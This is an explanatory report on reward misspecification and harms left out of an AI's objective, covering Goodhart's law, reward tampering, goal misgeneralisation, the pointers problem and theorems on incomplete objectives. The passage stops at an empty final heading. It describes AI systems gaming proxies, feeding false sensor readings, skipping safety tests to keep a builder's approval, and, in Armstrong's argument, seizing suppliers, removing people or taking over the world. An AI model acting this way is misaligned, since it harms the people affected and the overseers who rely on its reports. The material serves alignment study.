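# When an Optimiser Ignores Harms Nobody Thought to Measure

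## What it means for an objective to leave out a harm

Engineers who build an AI system usually give it something to maximise, such as a game score, a count of correct answers or a prediction of what users will like. The system then compares possible actions by that number. People care about much more than any one number measures, and the actions that raise it most sometimes do damage it doesn't measure. Researchers call this problem misspecification, negative side effects or reward hacking, among other names. It also affects schools that are guided by test scores and walkers who are guided by step counts.

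*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a hypothetical city that cannot afford to monitor speed on every road. The city monitors only the highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Suppose that software runs this city's signals and ramp lights to maximise average highway speed.

The true objective is everything the designers and residents care about, whether or not anyone has written it down, including getting to work, crossing the road safely and sleeping at night. The proxy objective is the score the software optimises, here average highway speed. An omitted dimension is a feature that matters to the true objective but does not appear in the proxy, such as delay on side streets. An unmeasured harm is damage along an omitted dimension. Even if an instrument detects the harm, it counts as unmeasured if the reading never enters the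 score. An unknown harm is an unmeasured harm that the designers do not know exists.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give several reasons why designers don't simply optimise the true objective. Complex aims are hard to put into equations, systems meet situations that no designer foresaw, and some consequences are subtle and arrive late. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place soon, with nothing broken, but writes a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and bad placement. A formula of this sort is good enough for some tasks, and Rudner and Toner give image classification as an example.

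The true objective is a function of *n* features of the world, and the proxy is a function of only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Neth calls this a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and it is the clearest case of an omitted harm. A proxy can also go wrong by including all the right features but giving them the wrong weights, or by tracking something people don't value but that usually accompanies something they do.

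An omission does no damage by itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the gap between the two objectives as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and counts a proxy as misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. If the gap were the same for every option, the proxy would still pick the right one. Trouble needs a gap that varies between options, and a system that searches far enough to find the options where it is large. Some invented numbers for the traffic software show how this goes:

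| Plan | Highways (in the proxy) | Side streets (omitted) | Total for residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retime the signals | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Hold cars briefly at the ramps | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| Close the ramps | +9 | −12 | −3 |

If the software can only retime signals or hold cars briefly, it will hold cars briefly, and the residents get the better of the two plans. If it can also close ramps, it will close them. The proxy is the same in both cases, but the second involves more optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how widely and how well a system searches for options that score high on the proxy objective.

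Pan and colleagues tested something close to this in simulation. They measured optimisation pressure by the range of behaviours open to an agent, which depends on the size of its network, the length of its training, and how finely it can act and observe. In one task, the true objective included short commutes, which the proxy replaced with average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute. Across four simulators and nine flawed proxies, the true reward dropped for five proxies but not for the other four, even though the experiments were designed to look for such drops.

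### Four ways a dimension goes missing

A dimension can drop out at several points between the world and the score.

- Nobody knows the fact. Suppose that tyre dust contains a compound that injures the lungs, and that no one has found this out. Then no one builds a sensor for it, and no one argues about how much it should count.
- People know the fact and nobody measures it. Everyone in the traffic office knows about the queues on side streets, but all the sensors are on the highway.
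- Somebody measures it and the designer gives it no weight. The city's noise meters run every night and their readings go into a drawer.
- Nobody considered the value at all. A faster road cuts a neighbourhood in two, and old people stop visiting friends on the far side. The facts are in plain view. It just never occurred to the planners that those visits were something to protect.

This report calls the four kinds of omission the unknown fact, the missing measurement, the zero weight and the unconsidered value, and sorts later cases by them because their remedies differ. A zero weight can be fixed by editing one line of the score. Fixing a missing measurement takes instruments and money, and sometimes no suitable instrument exists. Consulting more of the people affected may reveal an unconsidered value. None of these remedies helps with an unknown fact, which needs either research or a precaution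 that works even when nobody knows what the harm is. A case can also move from one category to another. Once a chemist identifies the compound in the tyre dust, for example, the unknown fact becomes a missing measurement.

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies differently, by three forms of error. Misweighting gives the right concerns the wrong relative importance, with a weight of zero as the extreme case. Wrong scope means measuring over too small an area or too short a time, as with the highway sensors. An ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as speed for commuting time. The scheme has no place for the unknown fact, and could hardly have one, because the researchers must write down the true reward before they can score an agent in a simulator. They therefore already know every harm they will count.

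### Tampering and misgeneralisation

Writers often discuss two other failures alongside this one. One is reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the process that produces its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides it into tampering with the program that computes the reward and tampering with the information that program receives, and explicitly excludes gaming a badly chosen reward. In one of the paper's real examples, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat. The traffic software would be tampering if it fed false readings to the speed sensors. Closing the ramps isn't tampering, because the sensors are working properly and the highway really is faster.

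Gaming and tampering need different fixes. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward could in principle cure gaming, but tampering bypasses or alters whatever reward the designers supply. Adding side-street delay to the score would fix the problem of the closed ramps but not that of the forged readings.

The other related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its designers trained it on, even though the training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully past obstacles while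 its reward, which it could observe, fell further and further below zero. The designers had left nothing out of the reward, but the agent had learned to follow its partner, which in training had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

The failures affect the score differently, which gives a practical way to tell them apart. In the spheres experiment the score fell, so anyone monitoring it would have seen that something was wrong. When the system tampers with the score, it rises but becomes meaningless. When the objective omits a dimension, the score rises and is accurate, so the failure is harder to spot from the score alone. Real systems can fail in more than one way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then misgeneralise it.

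### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary management that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. In the looser version now in common use, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with an example from basketball.

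Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is the goal plus some error, so part of the highest proxy value probably comes from the error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who by Garrabrant's account is only 6′3″. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the game to grow taller. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as hopeful players who lie about their height because scouts select on it.

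The kind of Goodhart effect an omitted dimension produces depends on how that dimension behaves. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a case that fits, in which the goal depends on several factors and the metric relates to only some of them. In their simple model, the goal equals the metric plus an ignored factor *X*, plus random error. If *X* varies the way ordinary error does, the result is a worse case of regressional Goodhart, which is fairly benign. The winning plan disappoints, but as Garrabrant points out, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet when noise is the only problem.

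If *X* has a different distribution from the error that the designer assumed, or responds non-linearly, the result is extremal Goodhart. For example, side streets can absorb a few extra cars, but at some point the queue reaches the next junction and traffic stops. Garrabrant uses a simple geometric model to show how optimisation pressure causes this. In the model, a proxy and a goal are positively correlated, and limits on what is possible rule out every point beyond a certain distance from the average. An optimiser draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points improves both the proxy and the goal. The two remain correlated across the possible points, but with enough draws the limits determine which point is chosen. That point is close to the highest proxy value the limits allow, where the goal is back at its average.

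Both of these arise from selection among existing options. An AI system that acts on the world can also change the ignored factor itself, which introduces the other two mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant call one such case the normal cobra effect, after the story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An agent with an incentive to raise the metric alters a cause that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the system. One such constant was that the ramps stayed open while the city collected its traffic data. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the effect as adversarial Goodhart and describe its mechanism as causal. "Adversarial" may wrongly suggest that the traffic software is meant to harm residents, when the effect requires only that its objective differ from theirs.

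*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails favour the strong law. An omitted harm that is usually trivial and occasionally enormous would plausibly produce a long-tailed discrepancy.

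### From Midas to the cleaning robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that optimisers often push the variables missing from their objective to extremes. He names the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp as old versions of the same problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and this included his food.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the form of the argument that AI safety took up. It describes an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until an outcome chosen by the user occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. He can't enter a request in English, so he has the device favour futures in which her body is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks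 her neck. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which the user presses it. But a press is only a proxy for regret, and a burning beam flattens him before he can reach the button.

Yudkowsky argues that patching fails because each patch records one of the user's judgments but not the values behind it. The user forbids the explosion because he foresees that it would kill his mother, and he values her life. There are too many possible futures for him to record a judgment on each, and he cannot list the relevant values beforehand because which ones matter depends on the route the device takes. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

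That is a very strong conclusion to draw from one story, especially one that assumes a device that searches every physically possible future, which is about as much optimisation pressure as anyone could imagine. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to correct a common misreading. He writes that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and so how much a designer has to get into the system's goals. It does not claim that an AI would be unable to understand or predict those values. The user in the story knows that explosions kill people, but what he entered gives his mother's survival no weight, so the essay is not about ignorance of facts either.

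Nine years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) framed the idea as a research problem called negative side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so a robot pursuing it can cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues distinguished this from reward hacking, in which a cleaning robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, or pours bleach down the drain because someone chose bleach consumption as the measure of cleaning.

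"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that side effects are bad on average. The present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help. This made a general remedy look possible, such as a side-effect penalty, which lowers the system's score for changing the world more than its task requires. The paper was a research agenda, with a fictional robot and suggestions for toy experiments. Its examples of side effects were also easy to notice, since anyone in the office would spot a smashed vase or a dead socket the same afternoon.

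## The builder who does not know a gas is toxic

Suppose a builder asks a machine to design a cheap, warm, quiet house. The machine tries combinations of walls, windows and fillers, and finds a sealant that closes the gaps around the window frames better and more cheaply than its rivals. For years after it sets, the sealant gives off a colourless, odourless gas containing a compound that slowly damages people's lungs. The builder doesn't know this, and no regulator has listed the compound as a pollutant. He cares about the people who will live in the house, and would choose another sealant if he knew.

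The house is an invented example. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a similar case, in which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works and he shares the plans online, but he never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and it could. The model would have answered correctly if he had asked. The house example doesn't require anyone to know about the gas. Whether a machine that did know would warn the builder is a separate question.

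### How a search finds the gas

A small model shows what happens as the machine compares more designs. Let each design's saving be *s* = *g* + *x*, where *x* is the amount of gas the design emits and *g* is everything else that makes a house cheap to build and run, such as a good layout. The sum includes *x* because more sealant increases both the gas and the saving. Both *g* and *x* are measured in standard deviations from the average design, and they vary independently, each following a bell curve. The machine measures only *s* and keeps the design with the highest value.

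Since *g* and *x* contribute equally to the spread of *s*, each accounts on average for half of any unusually large saving, so a design with a saving of 4 has an expected emission of 2. The expected saving of the best of *n* designs is √2 times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, and its expected emission is half that saving. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million.

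| Designs compared | Expected saving | Expected gas emission | Chance that emission exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 73% |

The last column matters if lungs can tolerate the gas up to some dose. Suppose the dangerous level is three standard deviations above average. A builder who picked designs at random would exceed it in about one house in 740. The machine that compares a million designs exceeds it in nearly three houses out of four, although it has no information about the gas and nobody has asked it to produce any.

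The occupants end up worse off only if the gas is harmful enough. If each unit of gas reduces their health by *c* units, measured on the same scale as the saving, the expected benefit of the chosen house is (2 − *c*) times its expected emission. With *c* at 3, the expected benefit is −1.1 after ten designs and −3.4 after a million, so a longer search hurts them more. With *c* at 1.5, each unit of gas still does more harm than the saving is worth, but the occupants gain from a longer search because the machine also finds better layouts. Choosing by a score that leaves out a real harm can therefore still be better than choosing at random.

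If the gas comes instead from a varnish that has no effect on cost, warmth or noise, the saving is just *g*. The winning design's emission is then that of a house picked at random, with an expected value of zero, however many designs are searched. If the cleaner sealant were also the cheaper one, so that *s* = *g* − *x*, a search through a million designs would push the expected emission down to −3.4. If the link were weak, with *s* = *g* + 0.1*x*, the best of a million designs would emit only about half a standard deviation more than average. So an omitted dimension gets worse under a search like this one only if making it worse tends to raise the score.

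The best-known statement of the problem omits that condition. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He wrote this for an online discussion of a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) had compared the fear of machines taking over to religious superstition.

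Russell's sentence is incomplete as mathematics. An objective that ignores a variable gives the optimiser no reason to raise or lower it. If nothing else connects the variable to the score, every value does equally well, as with the varnish, and the outcome depends on how the optimiser breaks ties. Ignored variables take extreme values because they are connected to variables that do affect the score. A safer sealant costs the builder more, and a thicker wall leaves a smaller room.

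Such connections seem common for harms. Avoiding a harm usually takes money, materials or time, and a design that saves them scores higher. But some things the objective omits improve as the score rises. For example, a warm, dry house also grows less mould. Russell's "often" is probably fair for things that take resources to protect, but it is much less convincing as a claim about everything an objective leaves out.

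How extreme the gas level gets also depends on what the machine controls. In the model, the machine picks from finished designs, and the gas reaches 3.4 standard deviations, which may be well short of what is physically possible. A machine that could set the quantity of sealant directly would keep adding it as long as each extra tube was worth its price. The next section works through a theorem on incomplete objectives that gives exact conditions for this kind of loss.

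### Asking for less

One possible remedy, which works well in the model, is to ask for a decent saving rather than the largest possible one. If the builder asks for a design with a saving of exactly 1, the expected emission is 0.5, however many designs the machine searches.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that the remedy is weaker than it looks. He imagines an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods make 10, efficient methods make 15, innovative ones make 30, dominating the world's widget industry makes 10,000, and taking over the world makes far more. An AI that maximises widgets would favour taking over the world. An AI that has to make 15 could apparently use the efficient methods and stop.

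The difficulty appears once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that the AI's score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. Write *v* − 15 as the sum of two parts: the random deviation of *v* from its own average, and the gap between that average and 15. When one squares the sum and takes the expectation, the cross term disappears, because the random deviation averages zero. What remains is

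E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

The AI can remove the second term, the bias, by doing the job as people expect. It can always improve its score by making *v* more predictable, which reduces the first term, the variance. Armstrong points out that a variance close to zero is itself a very unusual value. To reach it, the AI might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove any people who could interfere. The argument doesn't depend on the square, because any function that peaks at 15 falls away on both sides and so penalises spread.

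The same thing can happen in the house. Let *v* be the yearly saving in hundreds of pounds, with a target of 15. A slightly draughty design saves 15 on average, but its heating bill varies with the wind, giving a standard deviation of 3 and a score of −9. A design with twice as much sealant saves only 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. It scores −1 for variance and −1 for bias, or −2 in total. The machine picks this second house, which has more gas, even though its average saving misses the target. The gas is linked to the score through the variance, not through the size of the saving.

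A commenter on Armstrong's post extends the argument to almost any goal. An AI that could take over the world would have to take seriously the risk of a rival doing so first, and preventing that would reduce variance.

In the builder's case, a modest target lowers the danger without removing it. Removing all the variance from the draughty house gains a machine only 9 points, whereas there is no limit to what a machine that maximises savings can gain. But if nothing else in the score weighs against it, the last hundredth of a point is still worth taking, however much harm that does along an omitted dimension. Armstrong's step from there to world control also assumes that the machine has the means to attempt it, and a program that compares drawings of houses does not.

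### Four objectives for the same house

The builder can't write out the true objective in full, so he has to give the machine a substitute, and there are at least four he might try.

The machine scores each design on its price, heat loss and noise level. The score leaves out the gas because the builder doesn't know it is toxic. Even with full data on the gas's toxicity, the machine would still choose the sealant that gives it off, because harm to people's lungs doesn't affect the score.

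The machine shows the builder each finished design, and he says how much he likes it. His approval covers far more than the feature list, because he will object to an ugly staircase or a dark kitchen without having listed either. But he won't object to the gas, because his approval can only reflect what he notices and understands.

The builder could add a rule that no design may exceed the legal limit for any compound on a list of regulated pollutants. This lets him use the work of every chemist whose findings have reached the regulator, without having to understand it. The rule fails here because the toxic gas isn't on the list. It could even increase the harm by excluding sealants with listed compounds, since the remaining designs may then rely more heavily on the sealant that nobody has examined.

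When the score includes the occupants' actual lung health along with price, warmth and noise, the gas counts against the design whether or not anyone has heard of it.

Portable air conditioners offer a real comparison between buyers' approval and regulation. According to participants in the discussion of *Everything I need to know about takeoff speeds I learned*, buyers didn't notice that their machines were pulling hot air into the house, while the US Department of Energy adopted an efficiency standard that counted it. One participant thinks the department could easily have left it out, for example because of pressure from manufacturers or because it made measurement harder, but not because it failed to notice. If he is right, a regulator's omission in such a case would be a missing measurement or a zero weight. In the toxic house, the gas's toxicity is unknown, so a regulator would not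 have the advantage of noticing what buyers miss.

Scoring the occupants' health gives the machine a reason to find out whether the gas is toxic, but doesn't tell it the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the sealant saves 1 unit and the machine puts the chance that the sealant harms lungs at 10%. That harm would count as a loss of 30 units, while a laboratory test that settles the question would count as a loss of 0.5.

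If health counts, using the sealant untested is worth 1 − 3 = −2, and leaving it out is worth 0. Testing it first, and using it only if it proves safe, is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the machine runs the test. Under the feature list, the machine would use the sealant whatever the test found, so testing would only lower its score by 0.5. The incentive is worse still if the machine is scored on the builder's approval, because it loses his approval if he reads a bad result, and so scores best if nobody runs the test.

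Including health in the score can protect occupants from a danger the builder does not know about, but only if the machine assigns a high enough probability to harm. If it puts the chance of harm at 1%, using the sealant untested is worth 0.7 and testing first is worth 0.49. The machine therefore skips the test, and if the sealant is toxic, the occupants fall ill even under the best of the four objectives.

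The builder's problem is fairly easy to fix, because he lacks only a fact. He already values the occupants' health, so he would change his mind about the sealant if a chemist told him about the toxic gas. A landlord who reads the chemist's report and keeps renting out the house lacks that value, and learning more chemistry won't change that. The house could also affect a value the builder hasn't considered. Perhaps the walls block so much sound that an old woman living alone no longer hears her neighbours, and only she could tell him whether that is a loss.

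The same distinction separates the builder from the man with Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, who knew the relevant facts but left a value out of his request. The feature list combines the two problems. The builder doesn't know the gas is toxic, so he doesn't think to list it. The list also omits a value he holds, so the machine's choices wouldn't change even if it learned that the gas is toxic.

### Why "actual health" is hard to specify

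No instrument measures health directly. A designer who wants to score it has to use measures such as clinic visits, blood tests or questionnaires, and each of these can improve while the occupants' lungs get worse. For example, occupants make fewer clinic visits if the house is far from a clinic. The objective that would have protected the occupants, their health, therefore tends to turn back into a list of measured features.

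Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He claims that human values are mostly a function of latent variables. A latent variable is something a person's model of the world includes to explain observations, but which the person never observes directly. Eyes receive light, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people from it. Health is also latent, because the builder sees pink cheeks and steady breathing and infers health from them.

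His formal version treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model over a set of variables *X* and a utility function *u*(*X*), which assigns a value to each possible state of those variables. The person picks actions to maximise E[*u*(*X*)], the expected value of *u* according to their own model. A helpful machine should aim at *u*(*X*) itself, but by asking or watching the person it can learn at best E[*u*(*X*)]. In the house example, the two differ because the builder doesn't know the gas is toxic. His *u* gives plenty of weight to lung health, but in his model the sealant doesn't affect it, so he assigns the sealed house a high expected value.

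Wentworth adds that people evaluate their utility lazily, computing only the parts that a decision seems to affect. If *u* is a sum of terms and a choice changes only the third, a person can compare the options on that term alone. The builder compares sealants on price and fit and leaves out the term for health, because he doesn't know the gas is toxic. A machine that learned his values from his purchases would infer that he gives health no weight when he buys sealant. The indifferent landlord would buy the same tube, so the machine couldn't tell from behaviour alone which of them doesn't know about the harm and which doesn't care.

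Asking people which outcomes they prefer doesn't reveal harms they can't see. In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows a person snapshots of possible worlds to rank. The person ranks a world low if a news photograph shows mass graves, but misses killings that no photograph shows. The AI infers that people prefer their genocides "under-the-radar". If the builder ranked houses this way, the machine would learn to prefer houses where the builder doesn't see the occupants cough.

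Wentworth then considers having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. He gives three reasons why this fails. People can't work out all the effects of an action, their models of the world may be wrong, and an action may not fit into those models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into premodern people's models. The builder is an example of the second problem, because he doesn't know the gas is toxic and so ranks "use this sealant" first.

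One commenter disputes the premise that people value the real state of the world over their own estimate of it. On this view, a person wants a friend to be truly happy because a pretence would eventually break down, and discovering it would hurt. To test this, suppose the sealant is a slow poison, the occupants fall ill after the builder's death, and no doctor ever traces the cause. If only his present and future estimates mattered to him, he would have no reason to avoid the sealant, and his approval would be the right objective. Most builders would probably reject that conclusion, though the commenter could reply that they are imagining someone finding out.

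The problem is harder when the AI's model of the world is much better than the person's. The AI might represent the occupants as cells, proteins and chemical concentrations, with no variable called health. It then has to work out which function of those quantities matches what the builder means by health, and there may be no exact answer. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it reasons with the person's model, but the thing the person values may not exist in its own.

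Abram Demski, whose posts supplied the name "pointers", separates several problems that Wentworth's account treats as one. One is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully. Another is that two models may divide the world into different things, which he illustrates with depression. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. An AI might understand every symptom and still have no variable for depression. If its goal then became convincing people that depression had gone, it would be optimising what people believe.

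Demski's proposal starts from the fact that people already trust some judgments more than their own. A patient can believe that a good psychiatrist estimates depression better than the patient does, while still meaning the same thing by the word. So an AI should pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about well. The builder can accept this without knowing anything about the gas, because he already believes that a toxicologist knows more than he does about what harms lungs. Demski adds that the AI's estimate has to match the truth as the person would understand it, because an AI trained to agree with the person's own estimate gains by fooling the person. The builder still has to tell a trustworthy toxicologist from a persuasive one, and he could get that wrong as well.

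A review published under *The Pointers Problem* makes a related criticism. The reviewer thinks the question is important but not very new, and says Wentworth neglects the fact that people learn. On this view, a person has a range of hypotheses about the world, rather than one fixed model, and a way of moving between them. Their values have to make sense under each hypothesis. An AI could then adopt the person's starting beliefs along with their values, and it would outperform the person because it can observe and do things they can't. The reviewer counts access to a programmable computer as one of these advantages.

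That criticism removes much of the difficulty in the case of the toxic house. The builder would immediately understand the hypothesis "this gas damages lungs", and accepting it would not change his idea of health. His case is therefore much easier than that of the ghosts. It would be harder if his idea of health were itself mistaken. For example, a builder centuries ago who believed that bad smells caused sickness would have judged an odourless house healthy.

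Other commenters doubt there is much of a problem, because a capable AI will understand what people mean. One pointed out that language models already take "pass the butter" to mean the dish on the table. Wentworth had answered an earlier version of this objection by distinguishing what an AI knows from what its designers have trained it to do. Suppose training rewards an AI each time a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what the person wants and still supply a design whose side effects show up only after the person has pressed the button. The builder can now type "protect the occupants' actual health" and expect a language model to understand him, but the score that trains the model still has to come from something a person or an instrument can observe.

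## Proof that optimising an incomplete objective can destroy value

The machine that picked the toxic sealant chose from a set of finished designs, so it could do no more harm than the worst of them. A machine that adjusts the world directly isn't limited to such a set. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies this kind of machine mathematically and gives conditions under which optimising any objective that omits something people care about eventually leads to a loss, with no limit on its size. The proof is short, and later criticism has mostly been about the conditions.

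Economists worked on a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 paper on multitask incentives that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less teaching of whatever the tests leave out, and might do better to pay a flat salary. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared AI objectives to incomplete contracts. No contract covers every circumstance, because drafting is costly, people make mistakes and courts can't enforce every term. Law and shared norms fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such help, because its only connection to what the human wants is the objective it receives.

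### A house with three attributes

In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers called attributes, each measuring something the human cares about. The human's true utility rises with every attribute, so pollution has to be represented as air cleanliness. Limited resources rule out some states. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. It changes the state gradually, by any route, until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

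Suppose a house has three attributes: warmth *w*, quiet *q* and clean air *a*. The budget is *w* + *q* + *a* ≤ 12. True utility is ln *w* + ln *q* + ln *a*, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before, and a house with almost no clean air has very low utility however warm it is. The builder asks only for warmth and quiet, so the proxy is ln *w* + ln *q*. The house starts at (*w*, *q*, *a*) = (2, 2, 4), with four units of the budget unspent.

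| Warmth, quiet, clean air | Budget used | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4 | 8 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 12 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 12 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 12 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

On this route, the robot first uses up the slack by doubling warmth and quiet without changing the air, which raises true utility to 4.16, the highest this budget allows. After that, it can add warmth or quiet only by giving up clean air. The occupants remain better off than at the start until clean air drops to about 0.48. In the last step of the table, the proxy rises by 0.03 while true utility falls by almost 3.

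Early success is therefore no evidence of safety. A robot with the complete objective would also finish at (4, 4, 4) and could take the same route there, so even a builder who measured true utility perfectly throughout that first stretch could not tell which objective the robot had. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar pattern in the training of large models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality at first but stops doing so as the outputs become less like those the proxy was built on.

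The good start isn't guaranteed either, because the robot in the model can take any route to a high proxy score, including one that ruins the air first.

### The two theorems

A state *s* is feasible when *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its lower bound. *C* is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute. In the house, *C* is *w* + *q* + *a* − 12. By Theorem 1, for any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than *L* attributes, if the robot's state converges, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in the final state.

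To see why, suppose clean air were still above its lower bound when the robot finished optimising. The robot could give up a little clean air and use the freed budget for more warmth. This would raise the proxy, so the robot could not have finished optimising.

Each condition supports a step in that argument. Because *C* strictly increases in every attribute, reducing any attribute always frees resources. Because *C* is continuous, even a small amount of freed resources is enough to increase another attribute slightly. The proxy must strictly increase so that the robot can always use the freed resources to raise it. If the builder's formula did not reward warmth or quiet above 4, the robot could stop at (4, 4, 4). The state must converge because otherwise there is no final state to describe.

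Theorem 1 does not show whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it might even be the best available, if the omitted attributes matter little compared with what the robot gains by giving them up.

The second theorem deals with losses. They call optimisation *u*-costly if true utility ends at or below *u* whenever the robot drives the proxy to its highest possible value. (If the proxy keeps approaching that value without settling, true utility need only keep dipping to about *u* or lower.) Theorem 2 states an equivalence between two conditions:

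- For every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least *u* is compact.
- For every *u*, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than *L* attributes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly if the lower bound of *k* is below *B*.

A set of states is compact if it is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary, and bounded, meaning that every attribute stays within finite limits. Loosely, any large enough change to the world produces a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

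Compactness guarantees that, among feasible states with true utility of at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. Cutting the omitted attribute a little further from that state frees resources to increase a listed one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with true utility of at least *u*, so a robot that maximises the proxy must end up in a state with true utility below *u*. The lower bound of the omitted attribute has to be low enough to allow that last cut, which is why *B* appears in the theorem.

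Neth gives an example in which compactness fails. Two attributes satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Each unit of *x* that the robot gives up lowers true utility by 1 but allows another unit of *y*, which raises it by 2. This trade-off stays the same however much *x* the robot gives up, so a robot that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility, wherever the lower bounds are.

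Most goods probably don't trade at a constant rate for ever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in true utility divided by the change in *C* when the attribute increases slightly. It measures how much utility the human gains per unit of resources used on that attribute. They prove that compactness holds under three conditions: each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, utility and *C* are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources. In the house, the sensitivity of warmth is 1/*w*, so the tenth unit of warmth is worth much less than the second.

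The theorem assumes a utility function defined for all real numbers, but logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so the house is a close analogue rather than a strict instance. The same argument still works, because a utility of at least *u* and a budget of 12 together keep every attribute away from zero. With the builder's proxy, *B* is about 0.48 for the starting utility of 2.77, and about 0.028 for a utility of zero.

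### When the loss is limited or never happens

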